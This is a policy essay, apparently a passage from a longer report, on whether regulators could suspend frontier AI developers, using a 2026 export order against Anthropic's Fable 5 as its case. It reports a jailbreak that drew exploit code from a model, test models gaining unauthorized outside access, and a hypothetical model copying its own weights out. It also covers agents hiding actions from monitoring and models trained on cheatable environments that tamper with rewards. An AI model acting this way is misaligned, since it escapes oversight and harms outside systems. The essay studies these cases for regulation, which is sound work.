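For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent to a suspended assurance would be a company-wide stop, in which an outside authority halts a whole class of the developer's work rather than one model or project. For example, a regulator might forbid a company to release any new model until it had fixed its safety reviews. No federal body in the United States clearly has this power. The Commerce Department came closest in June 2026, when its order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all users.

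### The parts of the sanction

OPRR could stop enrollment at Duke with one letter because federal rules and Duke's promise already specified who could stop which activities, and for what reasons. The table divides the research sanction into seven parts and gives a possible counterpart to each for an AI developer.

| Part | Research on people | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | An assurance that the regulator approves | A license to train, use or release advanced models |
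| Inspector | Federal staff who read protocols and minutes and interview board members | Officials who can read safety reviews and usage logs and interview staff |
| Trigger | A death, complaint or report | A serious incident, complaint or report |
| Ground | A failing system of review | Safety checks that fail in many cases, not just one |
| Scope | Federally funded studies on people | Training, internal use or release, as the order specifies |
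| Exception | Enrolled participants may continue if that is best for them | Users whom a sudden loss of service would endanger |
| Restart | A corrective action plan that the regulator accepts | A published list of repairs |

Developers already make promises that resemble an assurance. When Commerce lifted its order, Anthropic promised to give government partners early access to new models that matter for national security and to tell officials about serious ways around its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). But Anthropic does not need the government to approve these promises before it can work, so an official who thought the company had broken them would have no approval to withdraw.

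The government also has people who can examine models, such as the researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) who tested Fable 5's safeguards. Such tests can show what a model will do, but they reveal little about how the company makes decisions. OHRP discovered the problems at Johns Hopkins by reading minutes and talking to board members. An AI inspector would similarly have to find out who reads the company's internal warnings and whether anyone can delay a release.

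The grounds for a suspension are the hardest part to define. Federal rules specify how many members of a review board must attend a vote, and an inspector can count them. AI developers have no equally settled rules for what a competent safety review contains. Without such rules, an official has to argue from the incident itself, and one model's misbehavior may be as weak a guide to the rest of the company as an unforeseeable drug reaction is to the rest of a hospital. At Hopkins, inspectors looked beyond the incident by reading files from more than 60 protocols. A developer may have only a handful of advanced models, so inspectors would have to sample smaller decisions, such as those to give a model access to another internal system.

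The scope of a sanction would need more care for an AI developer than for a research institution. A study can't injure participants before it enrolls them, so halting enrollment prevents much of the danger. An AI model can do damage while only the developer's staff are using it, or during training if it can reach outside computers. An order against new releases would not prevent either kind of harm, and an order against training would leave every existing model running.

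### The Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for public use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

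On Friday, June 12, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. It forbade the company to let any foreign national, including its own employees, use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a license, whether in the United States or abroad. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the directive did not itself order a general shutdown.

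The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, described it as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon." He said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that Anthropic had refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). A senior official told FOX Business that the company's "recklessness" in responding had led to the order (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

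Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, removing Fable 5 gave the public little protection from this particular technique. Anthropic ran the test itself, but the government has not published an analysis that contradicts it. S&P Global reported that Jeffrey Kessler, head of the bureau that issued the order, told Congress the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and that he pointed to CAISI when members asked who had done the analysis. CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, objected that the government should have released some of its evidence if it had any.

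The order lasted 18 days. On June 26 the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that the classifier blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter ending the controls cited Anthropic's pledge to deter and address security risks and to work with the government on standards for future models.

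An outside authority issued the order, and it took effect at once, but it did not stop the whole company's work. It applied to two models, left Anthropic's others available, and did not forbid the company to train new ones. The stated concern was a weakness in one product's safeguards, and Commerce published no finding that Anthropic's system for reviewing safety had failed. The order was therefore more like an FDA clinical hold than the loss of an assurance. It was narrower than the hold at Pennsylvania, which extended to trials the FDA had not inspected.

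The process was also more secretive than OHRP's. Hopkins received a letter with 28 findings and, within three days, written terms for restarting. The letter to Anthropic gave no details of the security concern, so the company had to infer what to fix from conversations with officials. Lutnick later wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (NDTV Profit, *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5*, 2026). No general federal law requires a developer to get such approval before releasing a model.

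### Who can stop what

Commerce relied on its power over exports, which lawyers doubt extends this far. Its letter was an "is informed" notice, which Commerce uses to tell one company privately that it now needs a license to export something. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, yet it restricted foreign nationals of every country.

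Using a model over the internet may not even count as an export. Under the regulations, releasing technology to a foreign person in the United States is an export. But a person who types a question into Fable 5 receives only an answer, while the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on the company's servers. Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. It could reply that a rival can copy some of the model's abilities by training another model on many of its answers. The Harvard essay argues against this because the rules do not treat giving a foreign person a finished program as a release of technology, even though engineers can laboriously work out its source code.

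Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, calls the legal framework plausible on its face. Export rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, which might include some of a model's answers. But he thinks a ban on all foreign access is harder to justify. He notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would probably have been unnecessary if the controls already applied. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on June 23.

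If courts accepted the government's theory, Commerce could list all of a company's models in one letter. A developer that could not check nationality would then have to close its public services. But its American employees could still train and use models, and a developer that learned to verify nationality could keep its American customers. The Fable 5 order worked as a general shutdown only because Anthropic had no way to comply more narrowly.

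Other laws and proposals differ mainly in whether an official can stop anything.

| Measure | Status | Express power to halt AI work | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union's AI Act | Enforceable against general-purpose models since August 2, 2026 | One model, within the EU | Up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | In force | None | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
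| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 1, 2027 | None | Fines |
| White House accord of September 29, 2026 | Voluntary | None | None |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in committee | The system involved in an incident | Up to $20 million a day |

The European Commission's powers under the AI Act come closest to those of a working regulator. The Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model and demand access to it, including through its source code (Article 92), ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93), and fine a provider that does not comply (Article 101). But these articles apply only to models on the European market, and they do not let the Commission shut down a developer's training program because its safety department is in disarray.

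The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) a similar power over individual AI systems. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on July 23. DHS could order a company to stop running a system, cut off users' access to it or shut it down. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes this as a new power for the department.

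The bill has a detailed trigger but no ground of the kind OHRP used, because DHS would not have to show that the company's wider safety procedures were poor. DHS could act after a system's unintended conduct had killed at least ten people or caused $100 million in damage, a threshold that Ellen Roche's death alone would not have met. It could also act if a system hid its actions from monitoring, resisted a lawful shutdown, or pursued a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. None of these three conditions requires an injury, and the last, read literally, might include a programming assistant that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the fault.

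Every action the bill lists concerns the system involved in the incident, but DHS could order any action "proportionate" to the incident and might argue that this lets it stop related models. The company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, and DHS would have five days to answer. The order would stay in force during that time, and the request would fail if DHS did not answer. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington. The bill sets no conditions for lifting an order, so a company that had shut down a system might have to negotiate its return, as Anthropic did.

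The bill's coverage also has gaps. It excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that this may rule out the July breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by an OpenAI agent. The breach began in an internal test of an unreleased model. The bill also applies only to companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. On a literal reading, DHS could not have stopped Fable 5 in June 2026, because the model had earned nothing in 2025. But DHS could change these definitions by rule.

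In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the end of the year. Democrats won both chambers in that month's elections. Incoming committee leaders were already arguing against a select panel on AI that might take over some of their work (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring expects pressure for rules on advanced models but thinks divided government makes it uncertain what will pass and when (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

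### Leverage without federal grants

A university accepts federal supervision of its research because it wants federal money, so the government can usually stop the research by declining to pay for it. Developers of advanced AI, however, get most of their money from customers and private investors. Ghaffary and Eastland report that Anthropic was valued at $965 billion in its latest funding round and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

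The Pentagon has tested how much pressure federal contracts can put on an AI developer. In March 2026, after contract talks with Anthropic failed, it labeled the company a supply chain risk, a term it generally reserves for firms linked to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued in two courts. One paused the designation and the other declined to, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). The dispute strained Anthropic's relations with the government, but the company released Fable 5, its most powerful public model, three months after the designation. Losing federal grants would have disrupted a university hospital far more.

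Fines could replace some of this leverage, but they would have to be very large. The highest fine in the Kill Switch bill is $20 million a day, for defying an emergency order. A company that barely met the bill's revenue threshold would earn about $1.4 million a day from its technology, so the fine would quickly ruin it. But Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, News Anyway reports, citing CNBC. That single contract comes to about $41 million a day, about twice the maximum fine. A company with commitments on that scale might pay the fine for a few weeks if obeying would cost it more.

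A halt would hurt an AI developer even without a fine, because its bills would continue while its rivals caught up. NDTV Profit reported that the 18 days without Fable 5 were commercially costly. The government could therefore threaten AI developers effectively without funding them, but it would need a law that makes the order binding. Such a law would be harder to get than a condition on a grant, because the government would be prohibiting private work that it does not pay for, and courts would probably examine its reasons more closely.

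Officials can sometimes get developers to comply without such a law. In late June, while the controls on Fable 5 were still in force, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that at the government's request the company would first offer its GPT-5.6 Sol model only to partners the administration had approved. OpenAI cautioned that such oversight "should not become the long-term default." Its compliance resembles the sentinel effect that followed the suspensions of research, but a request has no published standard and a company can refuse it. Requests also work best on companies that want to stay on good terms with the administration in power.

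A law could also require the few firms that supply computing power to suspend service to a developer that had lost its license. Amazon, for example, provides some of Anthropic's computing, invests in the company and reportedly told the government about the jailbreak. Such a requirement would be easier to enforce than an order to the developer alone, but less effective against a developer that owned its data centers.

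### Proposals for a license

A license would be the most direct counterpart to an assurance. A developer would need it before starting certain work, and a regulator could suspend it. Days before the Fable 5 order, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment showed it posed "unacceptable risks." He also wanted protection against favoritism and arbitrary decisions. After the order, Rozenshtein thought that if the federal government was going to switch advanced models on and off, Congress would have to set proper standards and a defined process.

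Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, made the most far-reaching American proposal on October 1, 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes her National AI Charter Act, which would require every AI company to hold a public charter and renew it every ten years. A new federal authority would decide on charters for companies worth less than $1 billion, and Congress would decide for larger ones. Each company would have an independent chief safety officer who reported to its board, and executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. The proposal was still an outline in late November and did not define "AI company."

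The quarterly certificates would give the regulator something like the written promise in an assurance, with a named person responsible for its truth. But ending a ten-year charter would be a clumsy sanction. If officials can only end the charter of a company with hundreds of millions of users or leave it alone, they will nearly always leave it alone, and the company will know this, like the television station in Ayres and Braithwaite's example. A regulator would need to be able to suspend a license briefly, or only for training or releases. Letting Congress decide on the largest companies would also make those decisions slow and political.

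*Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control* (Landes, 2026) describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would impose a pause on systems trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations until a federal process for reviewing them was working. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The pause would halt far more work than any sanction on one company, but it would apply to careful and careless developers alike. Because a company could not avoid the pause by improving its safety reviews, the pause would not deter poor reviews in the way a suspension might.

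Critics of government control over releases say officials may act on weak evidence or set an impossible standard. Anthropic believes that no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to withdraw a model, new releases across the industry would essentially stop. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument is sound as long as jailbreaks remain this common. It supports a higher threshold for withdrawal, such as a jailbreak that unlocks many dangerous abilities at once. After the dispute, Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that would rate a jailbreak partly by how much it adds to what existing tools can do.

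Critics of the Fable 5 order complained that it gave Chinese developers time to catch up, NDTV Profit reported. Research institutions faced a milder form of this problem, since a trial that stopped at Duke could often recruit at another American hospital under the same federal rules. A halt to one American developer's training might instead shift the work to a country with weaker rules. An 18-day halt probably matters little, but one as long as the New York institute's 567 days would cover several generations of models. This is a strong reason to keep a halt short and to say at the start what would end it.

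### A worked example

Suppose Congress has created a license for developers of the most advanced models. To get one, a company must write a safety plan that a regulator approves. The plan requires a reviewer to approve each new kind of access that staff give a model inside the company, and someone to read every automatic alarm within a day.

One weekend, an unreleased model that engineers use to write software copies its own weights to a rented server outside the company. An alarm had flagged its unusual requests nine days earlier, but nobody read the alert. The company finds the copy on Monday, deletes it and reports the incident on Wednesday. The Kill Switch bill would allow 15 days for such a report, which seems too long when a model may have escaped its developer's control. The bill sensibly makes voluntary disclosure a factor in setting fines, and the regulator here should also be more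 lenient when a company reports promptly.

The regulator immediately orders the company to stop using that model and to preserve its weights and logs. This is equivalent to Hopkins halting the asthma study, and it requires no finding about the rest of the company.

Inspectors then visit to find out whether the unread alarm was an exception. Staff have given models new access 400 times in the past year, and the inspectors review 60 of these cases, chosen at random. If the company had skipped a required check in 5% of the 400 cases, the sample would have about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. One skipped check in the sample would justify action against the team responsible. If the inspectors instead find 21, spread across many teams, the true share among all 400 cases is probably between a quarter and a half. That would justify a wider order, regardless of how alarming the original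 incident was.

The regulator publishes the findings, gives the company ten days to submit an adequate plan, and names the date work will stop if the company does not submit one. Duke and Hopkins never received such a date. The regulator should skip the notice only if people are in immediate danger. In this example, the company offers more training but no additional reviewers, and the regulator suspends part of the company's license.

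The order forbids the company from releasing a new model or giving any model new internal access. It stops training only where the models being trained can reach outside computers, because the same unread alarms are supposed to guard against that. Training on isolated machines can continue, and public models that passed their own reviews can stay available, so that hospitals and other customers do not suddenly lose a service they depend on. If one of those models later proved dangerous, the regulator could move its users to an earlier version, an option the Kill Switch bill also mentions.

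The sanction should still let the company's engineers study the escaped model on isolated computers, because they cannot repair the fault otherwise. The Fable 5 order had no such exception for foreign staff, and Rozenshtein warned that such a control could bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. When it is unclear whether an exception applies, someone outside the company should decide.

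The order also lists what the company must do to restart. It has to hire enough reviewers to read alarms on time and re-review the 400 earlier decisions, beginning with the models that have the most access. Each team can resume once the regulator accepts its reviews. Outside monitors then check the first three times the team gives a model new access, much as monitors in New York check the first participants in each study. They should also listen to some early review meetings, to guard against hasty approvals like those at Hopkins.

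The speed of the restart would depend heavily on how many inspectors the regulator has. If each inspector can check two of the 400 decisions a day, five inspectors would need eight weeks and two would need 20. Checking a random sample of each team's reviews would be faster but would miss some errors. The law should give the regulator a deadline for answering each request to resume, and send the request to a judge if the regulator misses it. Automatically approving late requests would reward a company for overwhelming a small office with paperwork. Treating silence as a refusal, as the Kill Switch bill does with appeals, would let an understaffed regulator keep a company closed without deciding anything.

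## Whether such a sanction would strengthen safety teams in AI companies

A regulator could suspend only a few developers, so most of the benefit of licensing would have to come from companies that improved their safety work to avoid losing their licenses. At an AI developer, safety teams do most of this work. They test models for dangerous behavior, build safeguards and monitor what models do inside the company. They are the closest equivalent to a university's compliance office, although many of their members are also researchers.

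The argument that a company-wide stop would strengthen safety teams has four steps: leaders would fear a stop, safety staff could prevent one, leaders would therefore give those staff more money and authority, and that authority would reduce harm. Duke and Hopkins went through something like the first three steps after their suspensions, but nobody has shown that harm fell as a result. No outside authority has stopped a whole class of work at an AI developer, so the nearest evidence comes from voluntary pauses by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026.

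### The voluntary pauses

In July 2026 both companies disclosed that models under test had gained unauthorized access to outside computer systems. OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company used the pause to better isolate its training systems and expand monitoring. Fortune (2026) reported that work on customer products and other research continued.

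OpenAI paused more of its work in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. This time it stopped both reinforcement learning on its frontier models and their use inside the company, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

Anthropic stopped outside partners from testing how well its unreleased models could attack computers. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments (sets of practice tasks for training models), as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes.

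| Company | What it stopped | How long | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning on its latest models | Two weeks after the July incident | Ended |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until August 28 | Restarted |
| OpenAI | Some smaller experimental runs | Not given | Still on hold on September 1 |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days in September | Ended October 1 |
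| Anthropic | Outside cyber tests of unreleased models | Not given | Resumed by August 31 |
| Anthropic | Riskier training environments for unreleased models | Several weeks | Mostly resumed by August 31, with some still paused |

Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. This began in April, before the company knew of the July incidents, after its security staff had concluded that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defenses. By early summer, most of the teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work. Leaders can therefore put a large effort into safety without a halt to research.

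These pauses are weak evidence about an imposed stop, because each company decided what to halt and when to restart. In August OpenAI said it wanted "more evidence of alignment" before it began its largest run, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), but no one else had to agree that the evidence was enough. In a review earlier in 2026, two safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let AI agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Under an imposed stop, a regulator would have had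 to accept the fixes before training resumed.

The companies that paused were also willing to do so, whereas a sanction matters most for a company that would otherwise carry on. Their choices may not have been entirely free, because the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, which gave both companies reason to act before an official did. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI told reporters its August measures were part of a general tightening as models improve, not simply a reaction to the July breach.

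### How much leaders would fear a stop

Anthropic's decision to drop a safety commitment is the clearest sign that leaders fear stopping alone. The company had promised to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. In February 2026 it removed this promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic explained the change by referring to what would happen if one developer paused while others did not.

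Anthropic now also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Many of these goals require several departments to work together, which may help safety staff get colleagues to cooperate. But Anthropic would face only embarrassment for missing a goal, whereas its old commitment would have required it to stop training.

The change supports the first step of the argument. If a company that had promised to pause came to see pausing alone as too great a sacrifice, or even as harmful, a less cautious company would presumably fear an imposed pause at least as much. The change also shows why voluntary pauses are an unreliable substitute for imposed ones.

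But a short stop might not frighten anyone much. OpenAI went through two pauses within about two months and remained in business. The second lasted 11 days, or 3% of a year. A developer that expected one such pause every year, and cared only about lost computing time, would give up at most 3% of its computing to avoid it. SmarterX reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring will need about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. The monitoring would stay within the 3% limit only if those models used less than about 15% of the company's computing. Leaders who devote more than 3% to monitoring must fear something worse than an 11-day pause, such as a long stop or a serious accident, or simply think the monitoring is worthwhile.

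Other penalties seem too small to replace the threat of suspension. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July breach. He called it one of 80 known incidents and blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that he is seeking $2,500 per violation. That would total $200,000 if each incident counted as one violation, although a court could count them differently. OpenAI has more to fear from his requests that the judge order changes in its practices and make it give up profits from the risky ones.

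### What safety staff could prevent

OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report on the July incident that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. A safety team that noticed those signals and had the power to end the test might have limited the damage. The company has since set a goal of raising an alert within 30 minutes of worrying model activity.

Anthropic's staff had less evidence to act on. The company audits its models for dangerous tendencies before releasing them, but it later admitted that these audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present." Its earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar. Anthropic began checking its records on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

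Even a team with plenty of engineers can miss problems in work it does not monitor. The large security push that spring did not help here because it overlooked tests run by outside partners, where the incidents occurred.

The order against Fable 5 in June was even harder for safety staff to prevent. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes thousands of hours of attempts to defeat the model's safeguards before its release, some by the company's own teams and some by the American and British governments. The order still came three days after the release, over a kind of jailbreak that Anthropic thinks no developer can yet rule out. A company has little reason to pay for a safety team if it believes that even the best one in the industry could not have prevented such an order.

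The second step therefore depends on the reason for the sanction. Staff cannot promise that a model will never misbehave, but they can make sure that someone reads every alarm and that no model gets new access without a review. If a regulator stops work over repeated failures to do these things, a company has a reason to hire people who can prevent such failures. If it stops work over any alarming incident, the company may conclude that avoiding a sanction depends more on luck than on staff.

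### Money is easier to win than authority

The pauses directed resources to safety work. In August, only some of OpenAI's work on Astra met the company's new security requirements, and OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment while the rest was on hold. During Anthropic's spring effort, some researchers moved from model training to safeguards and security.

Whether safety staff can overrule colleagues who want to move faster is a separate question. The best example of such authority also comes from Anthropic and predates the incidents. By the spring of 2026, the company was creating training environments faster than it could check them. Some rewarded models for cheating, and others were impossible to solve honestly. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month and required every repaired environment to pass a new review. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and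 reinstated them only after they were fixed. But human reviewers did not always use the power that the rules gave the automatic monitoring system. Some dismissed its warnings as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, which investigated the July breach. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that he wrote that managers blamed his communication with METR but did not tell him what he had done wrong. He believed he was really fired for warning that the company was losing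 the ability to monitor what its AI agents think.

OpenAI denied this. In a statement reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said its investigation had found a breach going beyond what the researchers had described, and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. It has not published the evidence, so outsiders cannot judge who is right. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz argues that the dismissals, whatever their reason, will discourage others from speaking. That seems likely, since colleagues who do not know which conversation OpenAI considered a breach will probably talk less.

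The episode weakens the third step of the argument. Three prominent safety researchers lost their jobs at OpenAI even though the company was under intense public scrutiny, had just restarted its training, and was spending heavily on monitoring. Suspensions could help such researchers, because a manager who ignored their warnings would be creating grounds for one. They could also make managers more suspicious of safety researchers, because a researcher who talks to outsiders could supply those grounds. A law protecting staff who report problems to the regulator would make the helpful effect more likely, but it could not make managers trust those staff.

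### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outside researchers who work within a company and publish what they find. They have some independence that employees lack. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed them in September 2026, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give evaluators "employee-like access" too.

Anthropic announced its first such arrangement on October 15. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space, and access to internal tools similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessors have, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic can't block their reports, but it can ask them to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of how its models work. METR may then say publicly what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed with the removal. Other evaluators get less, such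 as SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit that does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine. Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank regulators' practice of stationing examiners permanently in the largest banks, but leaves out the important difference that a bank cannot dismiss its examiners.

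OpenAI's version is more limited. In November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Only two of the four seem able to interview staff, and none can read the company's internal messages, according to a critic quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, they must involve the company before having a substantive conversation.

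OpenAI replied that there are no standards for such work yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the program falls short of Altman's promise. The rule about unapproved employees is the hardest to defend, because outsiders most need to hear from engineers managers would not have picked.

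Neither program lets evaluators stop anything. Evaluators could still make a sanction work better, because a regulator with few inspectors could use their reports to decide what to inspect and to judge whether repairs had worked. They would also help a company's own safety team, whose warnings are harder to ignore when someone outside management's control has seen the same evidence. But if access remained voluntary, a company might grant less of it for fear that the evaluators' reports would lead to a suspension. A law would therefore need to make access a condition of the license.

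### Whether authority would reduce harm

Some experimental evidence supports the last step. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where it had found that models could cheat. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack simulated outside systems, and it would tamper with its own rewards. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly. If these results carry over to real use, a safety team with the power to remove such environments can prevent harm. However, Anthropic ran the experiment on its own models, and it warns that cheating in training is not the only cause of dangerous behavior.

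OpenAI's September pause also gave its staff time to test restricted systems by having teams of AI agents try to escape from them. Some agents got out, moved between systems and reached the live internet. The company fixed the weaknesses before it restarted. Without the pause, it might have found them only after another incident.

The September incident came about three weeks after OpenAI ended its first pause and restarted its largest run under new safety requirements. OpenAI says it contained the incident, which suggests that its monitoring worked better than in July, but a regulator could not have relied on the August repairs to prevent a repeat.

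AI companies can measure improvement faster than hospitals can. OpenAI used the July incident to design honeypots, which are tempting targets that a model should leave alone. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its normal safeguards, tried to reach them in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

Even if a model committed no violations in 100 such tests, its true violation rate could still be as high as about 3%, which would mean many violations over millions of tasks. Companies also write these tests after an incident, so they mainly check whether a model would repeat a known mistake.

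### Objections

A severe sanction could lead companies to hide incidents, and much of what the public knows about them comes from the companies. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its filters against biological weapons had not covered 133 million conversations between contractors and its models over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). A company that could lose its license over such a gap might fix it and say nothing. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that California's lawsuit already uses OpenAI's disclosures against it, including its admission that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts.

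Hiding incidents would also harm other companies. Anthropic looked for its own failures only because OpenAI had disclosed one, and might otherwise have taken much longer to find them. Leniency toward prompt reports would help more if the regulator also punished concealment more severely than the incident itself. This would work best when the victim is outside the company and may report the breach anyway. For purely internal failures, it would depend on evaluators who can read the logs and employees who feel safe enough to talk. The dismissals at OpenAI make this objection more serious than it would have been a year earlier.

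Safety work could also turn into paperwork, as critics say happened to review boards. AI developers are already moving toward safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case could become another long document that nobody reads, or it could force a team to say what evidence would prove its argument wrong. Inspectors can encourage the second outcome by repeating the tests themselves and checking how quickly staff answer alarms. A developer can often rerun a test on a model within days, an option inspectors rarely had at universities.

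The kind of paperwork companies produce depends on what a regulator punishes. After the Fable 5 order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised developers to consider whether they needed controls to establish their users' nationality. This is reasonable legal advice, but following it would strengthen the export lawyers and do almost nothing for the people who test models.

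The objection that a suspension would help rivals is weaker for domestic rivals. A regulator that stops a careless company helps its more careful competitors, whereas a voluntary pause helps less careful ones, which is why Anthropic no longer promises to pause voluntarily. The gain to competitors is a large part of what makes the threat of suspension effective. Foreign developers are a difficulty because the regulator can't stop them, however careless they are. Anthropic wants a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" across the industry. Wang, one of the researchers OpenAI fired, joined more than 1,300 other people in a petition asking the American government to slow AI development. International coordination would remove more of the foreign advantage than any penalty on one firm, but would be much harder to arrange.

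Users could lose a service they rely on. The Fable 5 order cut off a model that Anthropic described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. When the danger lies in training or internal use, customers can keep their products, as they did when OpenAI paused both. If the fault is in a public model, some disruption is unavoidable.

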